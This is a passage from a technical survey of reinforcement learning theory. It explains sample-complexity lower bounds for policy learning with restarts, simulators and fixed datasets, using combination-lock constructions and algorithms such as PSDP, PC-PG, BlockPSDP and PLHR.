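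If the learner could see the hidden states, a lock with 50 steps would take fewer than 200 episodes, because there are only 198 combinations of state and action, and the learner could recognise a state it had met before and try the other action there.

The learner instead sees one of 2^(2H) possible observations at each step after the first. Of these, 2^H belong to the good state and the rest to the bad one, but the learner does not know which are which. The environment draws uniformly from the observations that belong to the current hidden state. Almost every observation is therefore new, so the learner cannot tell from it whether its last action was correct. It can learn this only from the final reward, which a random sequence of actions earns with probability 2^(−H).

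Coverability is nevertheless 2, because the lock is a Block MDP with two hidden states per step, and for each state some policy reaches it with certainty. The class is complete because the correct action at a given step is greedy for every observation, whatever the policy does afterwards. This holds even in a bad state, where every action has value 0 and the correct action therefore ties for best.

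A learner that could restart from the good μ, which puts half its weight on each hidden state, would open the lock quickly with PSDP, which works backwards from the last step. At step 50 it tries action 0 from ten restarts. If that action is correct, each restart earns a reward with probability ½, so ten restarts without reward strongly suggest that action 1 is correct. Repeating this at every earlier step brings the total to 500 restarts, and the probability of any mistake is below 5 per cent.

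### Why a generative model does not help

With a generative model, the learner might try to create such a μ by naming observations at random, which would work if half of all observations were good. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prevent this by making good observations rare. A randomly named observation is good with probability 2^H/2^(2H) = 2^(−H), or about 10⁻¹⁵ for 50 steps. The uniform distribution over observations has a coverage coefficient of 2^H, while the best distribution's is 2.

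The good set cannot be too small either. If each step had only one good observation, the learner would soon detect that the same observation kept recurring. With 2^H good observations per step, repeats stay rare until the learner has made around 2^(H/2) visits.

The table gives the number of full or partial episodes needed for a lock with 50 steps. "Equal sets" means that each hidden state has half of the observations.

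| Access | Visible hidden states | Equal sets | 2^H good observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online episodes | under 200 | exponential | exponential |
| Generative model | under 200 | about 500 | exponential |
| Restarts from the good μ | under 200 | about 500 | about 500 |

The proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose the learner makes T rounds of queries, with one query per step in each round. With high probability, every new observation it queries after step 1 is bad, and every next observation it receives is one it has not seen before. It can then earn a reward only by following a chain of samples from the first step and taking every correct action. In T rounds it can test at most T of the 2^(H−1) action sequences that lead to the last step. Unless one of them succeeds, the data look almost the same whether the last correct action is 0 or 1. The total variation distance between the two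 cases, which measures how well any test could tell them apart, is at most T⁴H/2^(H−9).

This inequality is weak for moderate horizons. For 50 steps it rules out only learners with fewer than about 385 rounds, though for 200 steps the threshold rises to about 5 × 10¹³. A learner that knows the sizes of the sets can also solve the lock faster than by pure guessing. Good observations repeat sooner than bad ones because there are fewer of them, so the learner can look for repeats after each action and find the sequence one step at a time. For 50 steps this takes about seven billion episodes, which is far fewer than 2⁵⁰ but still exponential in H.

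"Proper" means that the algorithm must return a policy from the given class, and "deterministic" means that its queries and its answer depend only on the data. The lock seems to stay hard without either restriction. The proof bounds the average loss over randomly drawn locks, and a randomized learner is a random choice among deterministic ones, so its average loss obeys the same bound. If a learner returned a policy outside the class with a value of at least 7/8, running that policy a few times would almost certainly open the lock, and the recorded actions would then identify the right policy in the class.

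An earlier section described a chain on which policy gradients become too small to be useful. That result left open whether a better method of searching the policy class could succeed. No such method can succeed on the lock, because the samples contain almost no information about the right policy.

### What a value class adds

The difficulty changes if the learner has a realizable class F of value functions, meaning one that contains the optimal value function. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm for this case, SimGolf, that does not need to know the good μ. Besides realizability, it needs only small coverability and a local simulator.

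1. From the functions in F that it has not yet ruled out, it selects the one that predicts the highest value from the start. It then runs the greedy policy for that function.
2. For each state and action on the resulting trajectory, it returns to the state with the local simulator and draws many fresh next states.
3. It uses their average to estimate the Bellman update of every function in F at once, and rules out functions whose accumulated squared error is too large.

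With high probability, the algorithm never rules out the true function Q⋆, so the function f it selects predicts at least the optimal value, apart from sampling error. If f's greedy policy does worse than predicted, f must differ from its Bellman update at some states the policy visits. Since f fit the earlier data, the policy must visit states that earlier policies rarely reached. Coverability limits how often this can happen.

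Completeness is unnecessary because averaging many fresh draws of the next state removes most of the transition's randomness from the squared error. With only one next state per visit, that randomness remains, and the usual correction for it requires a complete class.

For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the number of samples is proportional to

H⁵C² ln(|F|/δ)/ε⁴,

ignoring further logarithms, where C is coverability for state-action pairs. In the lock C is 4, so this bound may seem to contradict the lower bound. The catch is the size of F. To be sure of containing the optimal value function, F needs a separate function for every way of dividing the observations into good and bad. For 50 steps, ln|F| is then about 2 × 10¹⁸, while the logarithm of the number of policies is about 35. If someone gave the learner a list of a million possible divisions that included the right one, ln|F|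 would be about 48 and the bound would be polynomial.

A realizable value class thus contains information that a policy class lacks. The optimal policy in the lock does not depend on the observations, but its value function must assign different values to good and bad ones.

SimGolf is not practical because nobody knows how to search F efficiently. The same paper describes a more efficient algorithm, RVFS, that requires stronger assumptions. One version of RVFS needs a class that contains the value function of every policy, a policy-completeness condition, and the existence of a μ with small pushforward concentrability. The paper also conjectures that a realizable F and small coverability are not enough when the learner has only online episodes. If so, SimGolf's guarantee would require the ability to return to earlier states.

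### Building a restart distribution from earlier policies

Assuming that the environment has linear structure also avoids the lower bound. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues) uses this assumption to build a restart distribution during training, from a single start state. The name stands for "policy cover guided policy gradient", and the policy cover is the collection of all policies learned so far. Each state-action pair has a known vector φ of d features. Every round has four steps.

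1. The learner forms the average ρ of the occupancy measures of all policies in the cover. To draw from ρ, it picks one of these policies at random, runs it from the start state, and stops at a random time.
2. It estimates the average of φφᵀ for each policy in the cover, adds up these matrices, and adds a small multiple of the identity matrix. The result is a matrix Σ.
3. It gives a bonus of 1/(1 − γ), equal to the value of receiving a reward of 1 forever, to every pair for which φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is at least a threshold β.
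4. It runs the natural policy gradient with ρ as the restart distribution and with the bonus added to the reward. The resulting policy joins the cover.

The quantity φᵀΣ⁻¹φ measures how poorly the cover represents a state-action pair. If every pair has its own feature, this quantity is roughly the inverse of the total weight that the cover's policies have given the pair. With fewer features, a pair that no policy has visited can still count as covered if its features are close to a combination of features already seen.

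On Kakade and Langford's 50-state chain, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal, the initial random policy mostly covers the states near the left end. The bonus rewards the learner for going to the edge of this region. Once a policy reaches that edge, later rounds can start there and go further, so the learner never has to cross the whole chain by chance.

The expansion has to end because there are only d directions to discover. Over N rounds, the averages of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ under each new policy add up to at most about 2d log N. Pairs with a bonus have φᵀΣ⁻¹φ of at least β, so new policies give them an average weight of at most about 2d log N/(βN). Eventually the learner's policies rarely reach pairs with a bonus, and they are then close to optimal for the original reward.

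The main guarantee is for linear MDPs, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in φ. The number of samples is polynomial in d, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε, the logarithm of the number of actions, and bounds on the sizes of the linear coefficients. It does not depend on the number of states or on a mismatch coefficient. The proved polynomial has factors of 1/ε¹¹ and 1/(1 − γ)¹⁵, which make it too large to be a good guide to the number of samples needed in practice.

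If the environment is not exactly linear, the final gap also includes a term √(2|A| ε_bias)/(1 − γ). Here ε_bias is the mean squared error, in the states that the comparison policy visits, of the linear function that fits best on ρ. As with the natural gradient in an earlier section, more samples do not reduce this error.

The lock has linear structure too, with four features per step, one for each combination of hidden state and action. But computing these features requires knowing which observations are good. PC-PG's guarantee assumes that the learner already knows this, so it does not conflict with the lower bound.

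Agarwal and colleagues tested a neural-network version on a pair of combination locks. The first action determines which lock the learner enters. At each level, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end, and staying on the right path brings a small penalty. One lock ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. The table shows the share of 20 runs that succeeded. RND is a bonus for unfamiliar observations.

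| Method | Length 2 | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PPO with RND usually reached the end of one lock, then kept to that route and stopped exploring the other. PC-PG avoids this because its cover keeps the earlier policies, so later rounds can still start in either lock. But these locks are much easier than the one in the lower bound, because the learner could directly observe which lock, state and step it was in.

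### Data chosen before any feedback

PC-PG chooses where to explore next using the data it has already collected. Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much worse a learner can do when all its data must be chosen in advance. An oracle that knows every environment in a family, but not which one the learner faces, selects the state-action pairs for the dataset or the policies to run to collect them. The learner then receives the exact reward and transition probabilities at every pair in the dataset, as if it had infinitely many samples there. The optimal state-action value function is linear in known features.

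Zanette's construction for finding a good policy has only three states, so covering the states is trivial and the difficulty lies entirely in the actions. In the start state, a safe action gives reward ½ and ends the episode. Every other action is a vector a with d nonnegative coordinates and length at most 1. The environment has a hidden unit vector w, also with nonnegative coordinates. Action a leads to an intermediate state with probability min(aᵀw/γ, 1) and otherwise ends the episode. In the intermediate state, the learner can again choose any such vector, with the same consequences.

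Each w has two versions of the environment. In one, the vector actions always give zero reward, so the safe action is best. In the other, a vector action a gives reward aᵀw − γ if this is positive and zero otherwise, and always choosing w has value 1. The two versions differ only for actions close to the direction of w, within about 11 degrees when γ = 0.98. If the dataset contains no such action, the learner cannot tell the versions apart, and whichever choice it makes may be worse than optimal by ½.

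Since w could be anywhere, the oracle has to place an action in every such region. Zanette summarises the number required as roughly (1/(1 − γ))^d, although the exponent in the exact expression is closer to d/2. With d = 20 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives more than 100 million queries.

An adaptive learner needs only d + 1 actions. It first plays γ times each of the d coordinate directions, and the resulting transition probabilities are the coordinates of w. It then plays w and checks whether there is a reward. On Chen and Jiang's tree, however, adaptive exploration does not help, because a toss at one leaf gives no information about where the better leaf is.

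Zanette's linearity assumption is also weaker than the one behind PC-PG. It requires only the optimal value function to be linear, whereas in a linear MDP the Bellman update of every function is linear. In Zanette's environments, the Bellman update of a linear function usually has a kink where aᵀw reaches γ, so the class of linear functions is not complete.

The same assumptions would make a finite-horizon problem easy. The oracle could choose d suitable pairs at each of the H steps, and the learner could work backwards from the last step, where the rewards alone determine the values. An infinite horizon has no last step to start from. Each observation links the value of one pair, with features φ, to the value of the next pair, with features φ′, so it gives information about the unknown coefficients only in the direction φ − γφ′. In some environments, subtracting γφ′ cancels most of φ in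 some direction, and the learner then learns nothing about that direction, even from exact data.

If the oracle specifies state-action pairs directly instead of running policies, the exponential bound holds even when every policy has a linear value function. Under this stronger linearity assumption, least-squares policy iteration with a generative model needs only polynomially many samples, because it collects new data for each policy it evaluates.

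## Lower bounds that hold even with a good restart distribution

A learner that could restart from the right μ would open the previous section's 50-step combination lock in about 500 restarts, partly because the policy class for that lock is complete. Without completeness, a learner may need exponentially many samples even when it can restart from a μ with a coverage coefficient of 4.

The problem again has H steps, A actions, a total reward between 0 and 1, and a separate restart distribution μ_h for each step.

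### What completeness guarantees

Suppose that policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP) draws n states from μ_h at each step h, and tries a random action in each before following the policies π̂ that it has already chosen for the later steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, its choice at each step comes within

ε_stat = O( √(A ln(|Π|/δ)/n) )

of the best choice in the class Π, on average over μ_h.

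By the performance difference lemma, the final gap is a sum over steps. Each term is the average gain from taking π⋆'s action instead of the learner's and then following π̂, in the states that π⋆ visits. As in the transfer theorem, this is at most C times the average gain of a greedy action over μ_h. If Π is complete, it contains a choice that is greedy in every state, so the average gain over μ_h is at most ε_stat. Adding up the steps gives

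V^π⋆(D) − V^π̂(D) ≤ H C ε_stat.

For a gap of ε, the learner therefore needs about AC²H³ ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² restarts in total, ignoring constants. With 50 steps, two actions, 2⁵⁰ policies, C = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 15 billion restarts, compared with about 10¹⁵ possible action sequences. Krishnamurthy and colleagues state the theorem for class coverage, but their proof uses only the coverage of π⋆.

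If Π is not complete, the bound gains a term C · (b₁ + … + b_H), where b_h is how far the best choice in Π falls short of the greedy action, averaged over μ_h. This shortfall depends on what the learner does at later steps, so a poor choice at a late step can leave the learner without a good choice at an earlier one.

### A failure in two steps

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that this can happen with only two steps. In a version of their example with rewards between 0 and 1, the learner always starts in the state "start". No policy reaches the state "spare", but μ₁ gives it probability 3/4. The probability q is very small.

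| State | Probability under μ | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (step 1) | ¼ | go to poor | go to rich |
| Spare (step 1) | ¾ | go to rich | go to test |
| Poor (step 2) | ½ − q | reward 0 | reward 0 |
| Rich (step 2) | ½ | reward 1 | reward 1 |
| Test (step 2) | q | reward 0 | reward 1 |

Each policy in the class uses one action for all states at step 1 and one for all states at step 2. "Always 1" is optimal in every state, so the class is realizable. The coverage coefficient is 4, because the learner starts in a state with probability ¼ under μ₁, and each of the two states it can reach at step 2 has probability about ½.

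PSDP begins with step 2, where action 0 earns ½ on average and action 1 earns ½ + q. Unless the learner takes on the order of 1/q² restarts, it may well choose action 0. If it does, then at step 1 action 0 earns ¼ · 0 + ¾ · 1 = ¾ and action 1 earns ¼ · 1 + ¾ · 0 = ¼, so the learner chooses action 0 again. This policy earns 0 from the real start, while "always 1" earns 1.

The completeness term accounts for the whole loss. With action 0 fixed at step 2, a greedy policy would take action 1 in "start" and action 0 in "spare" and earn 1 from each. The best policy in the class earns ¾ on average, so b₁ is ¼, and multiplying by C = 4 gives 1.

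The mistake at step 2 would have been harmless if μ₁ had drawn only the real start state, where action 1 is better whatever the learner does next. Putting probability on unreachable states makes it harmful because the class forces the learner to treat "start" and "spare" alike. Xie and Jiang had noticed a similar problem with fixed datasets, and later work calls it over-coverage. A coverage coefficient does not reveal this problem because it only measures whether the states policies visit have enough probability.

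Conservative policy iteration also fails here. If it starts from "always 0", it finds no improvement and stops immediately. But the problem is easy, since the learner could try all four action sequences from the real start. In his thesis, Li remarks that simple methods for small state spaces solve all the examples of this kind, which suggests that the failures come from a weakness of dynamic programming rather than a lack of information.

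### How the error grows with the horizon

Pushforward concentrability rules out the two-step example when q is tiny, because the step from "spare" to "test" is certain and so the coefficient is at least 1/q. With a moderate pushforward coefficient C and a realizable class, PSDP eventually finds a good policy, but its error can grow by a factor of about C at every step.

Let e_h be the average over μ_h of V^π⋆(s) − V^π̂(s), where both values count rewards from step h onwards. Suppose the learner took π⋆'s action at step h and then followed π̂. It would lose only what π̂ loses from step h + 1 onwards. Each next state has at most C times its probability under μ_{h+1}, and π̂ cannot beat π⋆ in any state, so this loss is at most C e_{h+1}. Realizability ensures that π⋆'s choice at step h is available, and PSDP's own choice is at most ε_stat worse. Therefore

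e_h ≤ C e_{h+1} + ε_stat,

and the final gap is at most H C^(H−1) ε_stat. Krishnamurthy and colleagues first proved a bound of this type, with 2C in place of C. They also proved one that is exponential in H for class coverage, provided that every μ_h is a distribution that some mixture of policies in the class produces from D. Such a μ is called admissible, and it gives no weight to unreachable states.

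They then construct an environment in which PSDP's error does grow this way, with an admissible μ. At each step, μ_h draws a common state more than half of the time and a rare state with probability 1/C. The optimal policy always takes action 1.

At the last step, action 1 in the rare state is worth C ε_stat. Its average advantage over μ_H is only ε_stat, so the learner may choose action 0. One step earlier, action 1 leads from the common state to the rare state, which is now worth nothing, while action 0 earns C ε_stat. In the rare state, action 1 would earn roughly C times more, but that state is drawn too rarely under μ to change the decision, so the learner chooses action 0 again. The amount at stake grows by a factor of about C with each step back. With six steps and C = 25, PSDP can lose more than 170,000 times ε_stat.

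### Agnostic learning with uninformative restarts

When the policy class is not realizable, Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that switching to a different algorithm does not avoid these errors. They construct a class of 2^H policies and a family of two-action environments in which the class coverage coefficient is at most 6 (4 in the construction used in their proof). Any proper deterministic algorithm that returns a policy within 1/16 of the best needs 2^Ω(H) samples in at least one of these environments, even with restarts from μ.

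The environment is another lock with a hidden sequence of correct actions, and each policy in the class again plays a fixed sequence. Besides the good and bad states, every step after the first has a distractor state that the learner cannot reach from D. The correct action keeps the learner in a good or distractor state, and a wrong one moves it permanently to a bad state. The rewards at the last step are as follows:

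- In the good state, the correct action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0.
- In the distractor state, the wrong action earns 1 and the correct one earns 0.
- In the bad state, either action earns 1 with probability ½.

Each step has 2^(H+2) observations, of which a quarter belong to the good state, a quarter to the distractor and half to the bad state. The learner is not told which observations belong to which state. Since μ_h is uniform over all the observations, the coefficient is 1/¼ = 4 for the good state and 1/½ = 2 for the bad one.

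A restart from μ therefore begins in a good state with probability ¼, a distractor state with probability ¼, and a bad state with probability ½. The table shows the chance of a reward of 1 from each type of state, and the average.

| Remaining actions | Good (¼) | Distractor (¼) | Bad (½) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Only the last one wrong | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
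| An earlier one wrong | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

After a restart, every action sequence earns a reward of 1 with probability exactly ½, so the rewards contain no information about the lock. The observations contain almost none, because the learner almost never sees the same observation twice. The learner therefore has to search from D, where it can learn something only by guessing at least the first H − 1 actions correctly.

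This environment barely violates realizability. The correct sequence earns the maximum reward from D, so the class contains a policy that is optimal from the start distribution. But no policy in the class is optimal in every state, because the best last action is different in the distractor state, which no policy reaches. μ also has a pushforward coefficient of 4, so a stronger coverage condition does not help an agnostic learner.

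### Realizable classes under all-policy coverage

That left open whether some algorithm could learn efficiently with restarts if the class is realizable. In August 2026, Li used the language model GPT 5.6 Pro to show that the answer depends on the coverage condition.

A learner may need 2^Ω(H) trajectories to come within 1/8 of the optimum even when all-policy coverage is at most 4. The construction that shows this has two actions, and its policies are 2^H fixed action sequences. Each step has four hidden states, each with exponentially many observations, and the states behave differently in the two halves of the episode.

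- **Good.** The learner starts here. In the first half, a wrong action leads to the bad state. In the second half, actions make no difference. The final reward is ½.
- **Bad.** The learner can never leave, and the final reward is 0.
- **Verifier.** A wrong action leads to the neutral state in the first half and to the bad state in the second half. A learner that makes no mistake receives 1.
- **Neutral.** The learner can never leave, and the final reward is ½.

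The correct sequence is now optimal in every state, so the class is realizable. The learner can reach only the good and bad states from D. At step 1, μ equals D. For the rest of the first half, it draws each of the four states with probability ¼, and in the second half it draws the good and bad states with probability ½ each. All-policy coverage is therefore 4.

From D, the learner receives a reward only if its first H/2 actions are all correct. Restarts in the second half are useless because they yield ½ or 0 equally often whatever the learner does. The table gives the reward after a restart in the first half, where the four starting states are equally likely.

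| First wrong action after the restart | Good | Bad | Verifier | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first half | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| In the second half | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| None | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The first two rows contain the same rewards in a different order. Since the learner cannot tell where it started, it sees ½ and 0 equally often in both cases. Only a sequence with no mistakes produces a reward of 1.

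This prevents the learner from working backwards. Restarting at step H/2 to test one action works only if the learner also knows all the correct actions in the second half. With 50 steps, a restart at step 25 requires 25 correct guesses in a row, which happens about once in 34 million attempts. Starting from D also requires 25 correct guesses. Completeness fails because the right action in the verifier state depends on whether the learner will make a mistake later. If it will, moving to the neutral state immediately is better.

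### Learning in blocks under pushforward concentrability

The verifier also makes the pushforward coefficient infinite, because it leads to the next verifier state at the start of the second half, to which μ gives probability zero. When the pushforward coefficient C is finite, Li's algorithm BlockPSDP reduces the growth with the horizon from exponential in H to exponential in √H. It divides the H steps into K blocks of L steps and works backwards through them.

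1. The learner restarts at the first step of the block.
2. It takes uniformly random actions until the end of the block and then follows the policies it has already learned for later blocks.
3. It estimates the value of each candidate policy from the trajectories whose random actions agree with that policy throughout the block. Since this happens with probability 1/A^L, it multiplies their returns by A^L.
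4. It keeps the candidate with the highest estimate for the whole block.

To choose within η of the best, the learner needs about A^L ln(|Π|/δ)/η² trajectories per block. In return, it no longer commits to a choice at one step before considering the previous one. Errors now multiply only at the boundaries between blocks. Let e_k be the average gap to π⋆ from the first step of block k onwards, over the restart distribution there. The argument for PSDP, applied to a whole block, gives

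e_K ≤ η and e_k ≤ η + C e_{k+1},

so e₁ is at most K C^(K−1) η. For a final gap of ε, the learner sets η = ε/(K C^(K−1)), which takes about

A^L · C^(2(K−1)) · K² ln(|Π|/δ)/ε²

trajectories per block. Longer blocks increase the first factor and reduce the second. The table gives the product of these two factors for 64 steps, two actions and C = 4.

| Blocks K | Steps per block L | A^L · C^(2(K−1)) |
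|---|---|---|
| 64 (ordinary PSDP) | 1 | 2²⁵³ |
| 8 | 8 | 2³⁶ |
| 4 | 16 | 2²⁸ |
| 1 (random actions throughout) | 64 | 2⁶⁴ |

Li sets K and L to √H, which bounds the total by a constant times (AC)^(2√H) H^(3/2) ln(H|Π|/δ)/ε². The best K depends on A and C, and is 4 in this example, but the exponent always grows as √H when A and C are fixed.

The proof needs pushforward concentrability because it analyzes trajectories of π⋆ that start from μ instead of D. A restart may begin in a state that is unreachable from D, and all-policy coverage does not limit which states π⋆ visits from there.

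### A matching lower bound

Li also uses a lock with K blocks of L steps and a pushforward coefficient of at most 8 to prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Every block has the same hidden key, a sequence of L correct actions, and each of the 2^L policies repeats one possible key. Each step again has four hidden states. Two of them, "one" and "zero", are permanent and lead to final rewards of 1 and 0, respectively.

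In the "real" state, where the learner starts, a wrong action leads to "zero". Completing the key in block k leads to "one" with probability 4^(−k) and to "zero" otherwise, except in the last block, where it yields the reward directly with probability 4^(−K). The expected reward from D is therefore ¼ for the right key and 0 for any other.

The "decoy" state hides the key from a learner that restarts. In block k, a wrong action in the decoy state leads to "one" with probability 4^(−(k+1)). A correct action leads to the real state at the start of block k + 1, where the learner has the same chance of success only if it enters the whole key again. In the last block, the learner earns nothing from a decoy state.

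A restart begins in a real state with probability ⅛ and in a decoy with probability ½. If the learner finishes block k correctly, it gains ⅛ · 4^(−k) from the real states but loses the same amount, ½ · 4^(−(k+1)), from the decoys unless it then plays the full key in block k + 1. The total chance of a reward is therefore the same for every sequence except one that finishes the current block and contains the full key.

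Nothing cancels in the last block, so the learner can test the final action in isolation. But the difference in reward is only ⅛ · 4^(−K), and detecting it takes on the order of 16^K restarts. The learner must either use that many restarts or guess a key of length L. With K = L = √H, both take 2^Ω(√H) trajectories.

The lower bound becomes large only for long horizons. With a horizon of 64 steps, the key has eight actions, so the learner can try all 256 keys from D. With 2,500 steps, there are 2⁵⁰ keys, too many to try.

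Together, these results determine how the number of samples a learner needs grows with H when the learner can restart from μ and all other quantities are moderate.

| Policy class | Class coverage | All-policy coverage | Pushforward concentrability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Realizable | exp(Ω(H)) | exp(Ω(H)) | exp(Θ(√H)) |
| Agnostic | exp(Ω(H)) | exp(Ω(H)) | exp(Ω(H)) |

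Realizability thus helps only in combination with pushforward concentrability, and even then the number of samples is not polynomial.

### Policy emulators

The locks in this section depend on the learner being unable to examine the same observation twice, which a local simulator lets it do. In the agnostic lock, the learner can then draw an observation at the last step and try each action on it several times. At a good observation the correct action always earns a reward, at a distractor the other action always does, and at a bad observation each action does about half of the time. The learner can use these differences to classify observations at the last step, and then use what it has learned to classify observations at the step before.

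Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for all Block MDPs, called PLHR (Policy Learning for Hybrid Resets). It combines restarts from μ with a local simulator and works for any policy class, including agnostic ones. The goal is to build a policy emulator, a small artificial decision process in which every policy in Π has nearly the same value as in the real environment:

|V^π(D) − V̂^π(D)| ≤ ε for every π in Π,

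where V̂^π is the value in the emulator. The learner can then compare all the policies in the emulator without collecting more data. An emulator does not have to reproduce the real transition probabilities, which would be hopeless with billions of observations.

A small emulator exists whenever some μ has a small pushforward coefficient C. We can build it by drawing n observations x′ from μ_{h+1} and giving each the weight P(x′ | x, a)/(n μ_{h+1}(x′)) as a successor of x under action a. No weight exceeds C/n, so a moderate number of draws reproduces the average next value for all policies at once. The learner does not know P, so it cannot compute these weights. PLHR instead finds suitable transition probabilities by experiment, working backward from the last step.

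1. At each step it draws a set of observations from μ_h to serve as the emulator's states, and estimates their rewards by returning to them with the simulator.
2. For each of these states and each action, it draws real successors and matches them with the emulator's states at the next step. A successor matches a state if certain test policies earn about as much from it as the emulator predicts for that state.
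3. It groups successors and states that match, and chooses transition probabilities that give each group the right total weight. Within a group, every policy in Π must also take each action about as often as it does on the real successors, because a policy may treat two images of the same hidden state differently.
4. It selects test policies for the current step and checks their predicted values against real trajectories. If a prediction is wrong, it looks for the transition responsible, corrects it, and resumes from that step.

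For each pair of emulator states, the test policy is the one whose predicted values differ most between them, so the number of tests depends on the size of the emulator, not the number of policies. Without the checks in the last step, predictions that were off by Γ could match a successor to the wrong state and make the predictions one step earlier off by 2Γ, and so on back to the start. Checking each test policy directly keeps its error below a fixed tolerance, so the errors add up over steps instead of doubling.

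With S hidden states, the number of samples is proportional to

C⁴ S²⁴ A³⁰ H³⁹/ε¹⁸,

ignoring logarithms, one of which contains |Π|. This is polynomial, but for the 50-step agnostic lock, with about 150 hidden states and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 10¹⁴⁸. Trying all 2⁵⁰ sequences would be far cheaper, and the polynomial becomes the smaller number only beyond about 700 steps. The result shows that the exponential barrier disappears, not that the algorithm is practical.

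It also rests on strong assumptions. The environment must be a Block MDP, μ must have a small pushforward coefficient, and the simulator must be able to return to any observation exactly. But the learner doesn't need a list of possible ways to decode observations into hidden states, which earlier algorithms for Block MDPs require. If the number of observations is small, the learner doesn't need the simulator either, since it can restart from μ until a given observation comes up again. PLHR therefore needs only polynomially many samples to solve the small examples on which PSDP fails.

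### The same obstacle with fixed datasets

Over-coverage is also an obstacle when the learner has a fixed dataset and a class F of value functions. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved Chen and Jiang's conjecture that good all-policy coverage and a realizable F do not suffice. Their environments have two actions and all-policy coverage of at most 16. F contains only two functions, and these include the value function of every policy, which is much more than realizability requires. Even so, any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples must lose a constant fraction of the possible value in some environment, where S is now the number of observable states.

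The number of samples needed thus grows without limit as the state space grows, even though the coverage coefficient and F do not. The dataset includes states that no policy can reach, and in a large state space these create spurious correlations that leave the transitions between the states that matter uncertain. Even a three-step version of the problem is hard.

The obstacle is that the dataset is fixed. Foster and colleagues note that the same coverage and the same kind of F are enough for approximate policy iteration if the learner can interact with the environment from μ. The learner can then follow each new policy from states drawn from μ and measure its value, whereas a dataset of single transitions only shows what happens one step later.

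A second theorem covers admissible data, which a mixture of policies could have collected. The required number of samples is then at least of the order of

min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) },

where C is the bound on all-policy coverage. The data here include no unreachable states, but they give a lot of weight to states that policies reach only with low probability at other times. This bound is weaker for moderate coefficients. For C = 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, the middle term is only 4, and C has to be close to 1,000 before it reaches a billion.

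A small coverage coefficient also does not guarantee efficient policy learning from a fixed dataset when the learner has only a policy class. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, according to Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

Pushforward concentrability helps less with restarts and a realizable policy class than with a fixed dataset and a realizable value class. Under this condition, Xie and Jiang's pairwise comparisons need only polynomially many samples from the fixed dataset. With restarts, the learner still needs a number of samples exponential in √H, even though it has more access to the environment.
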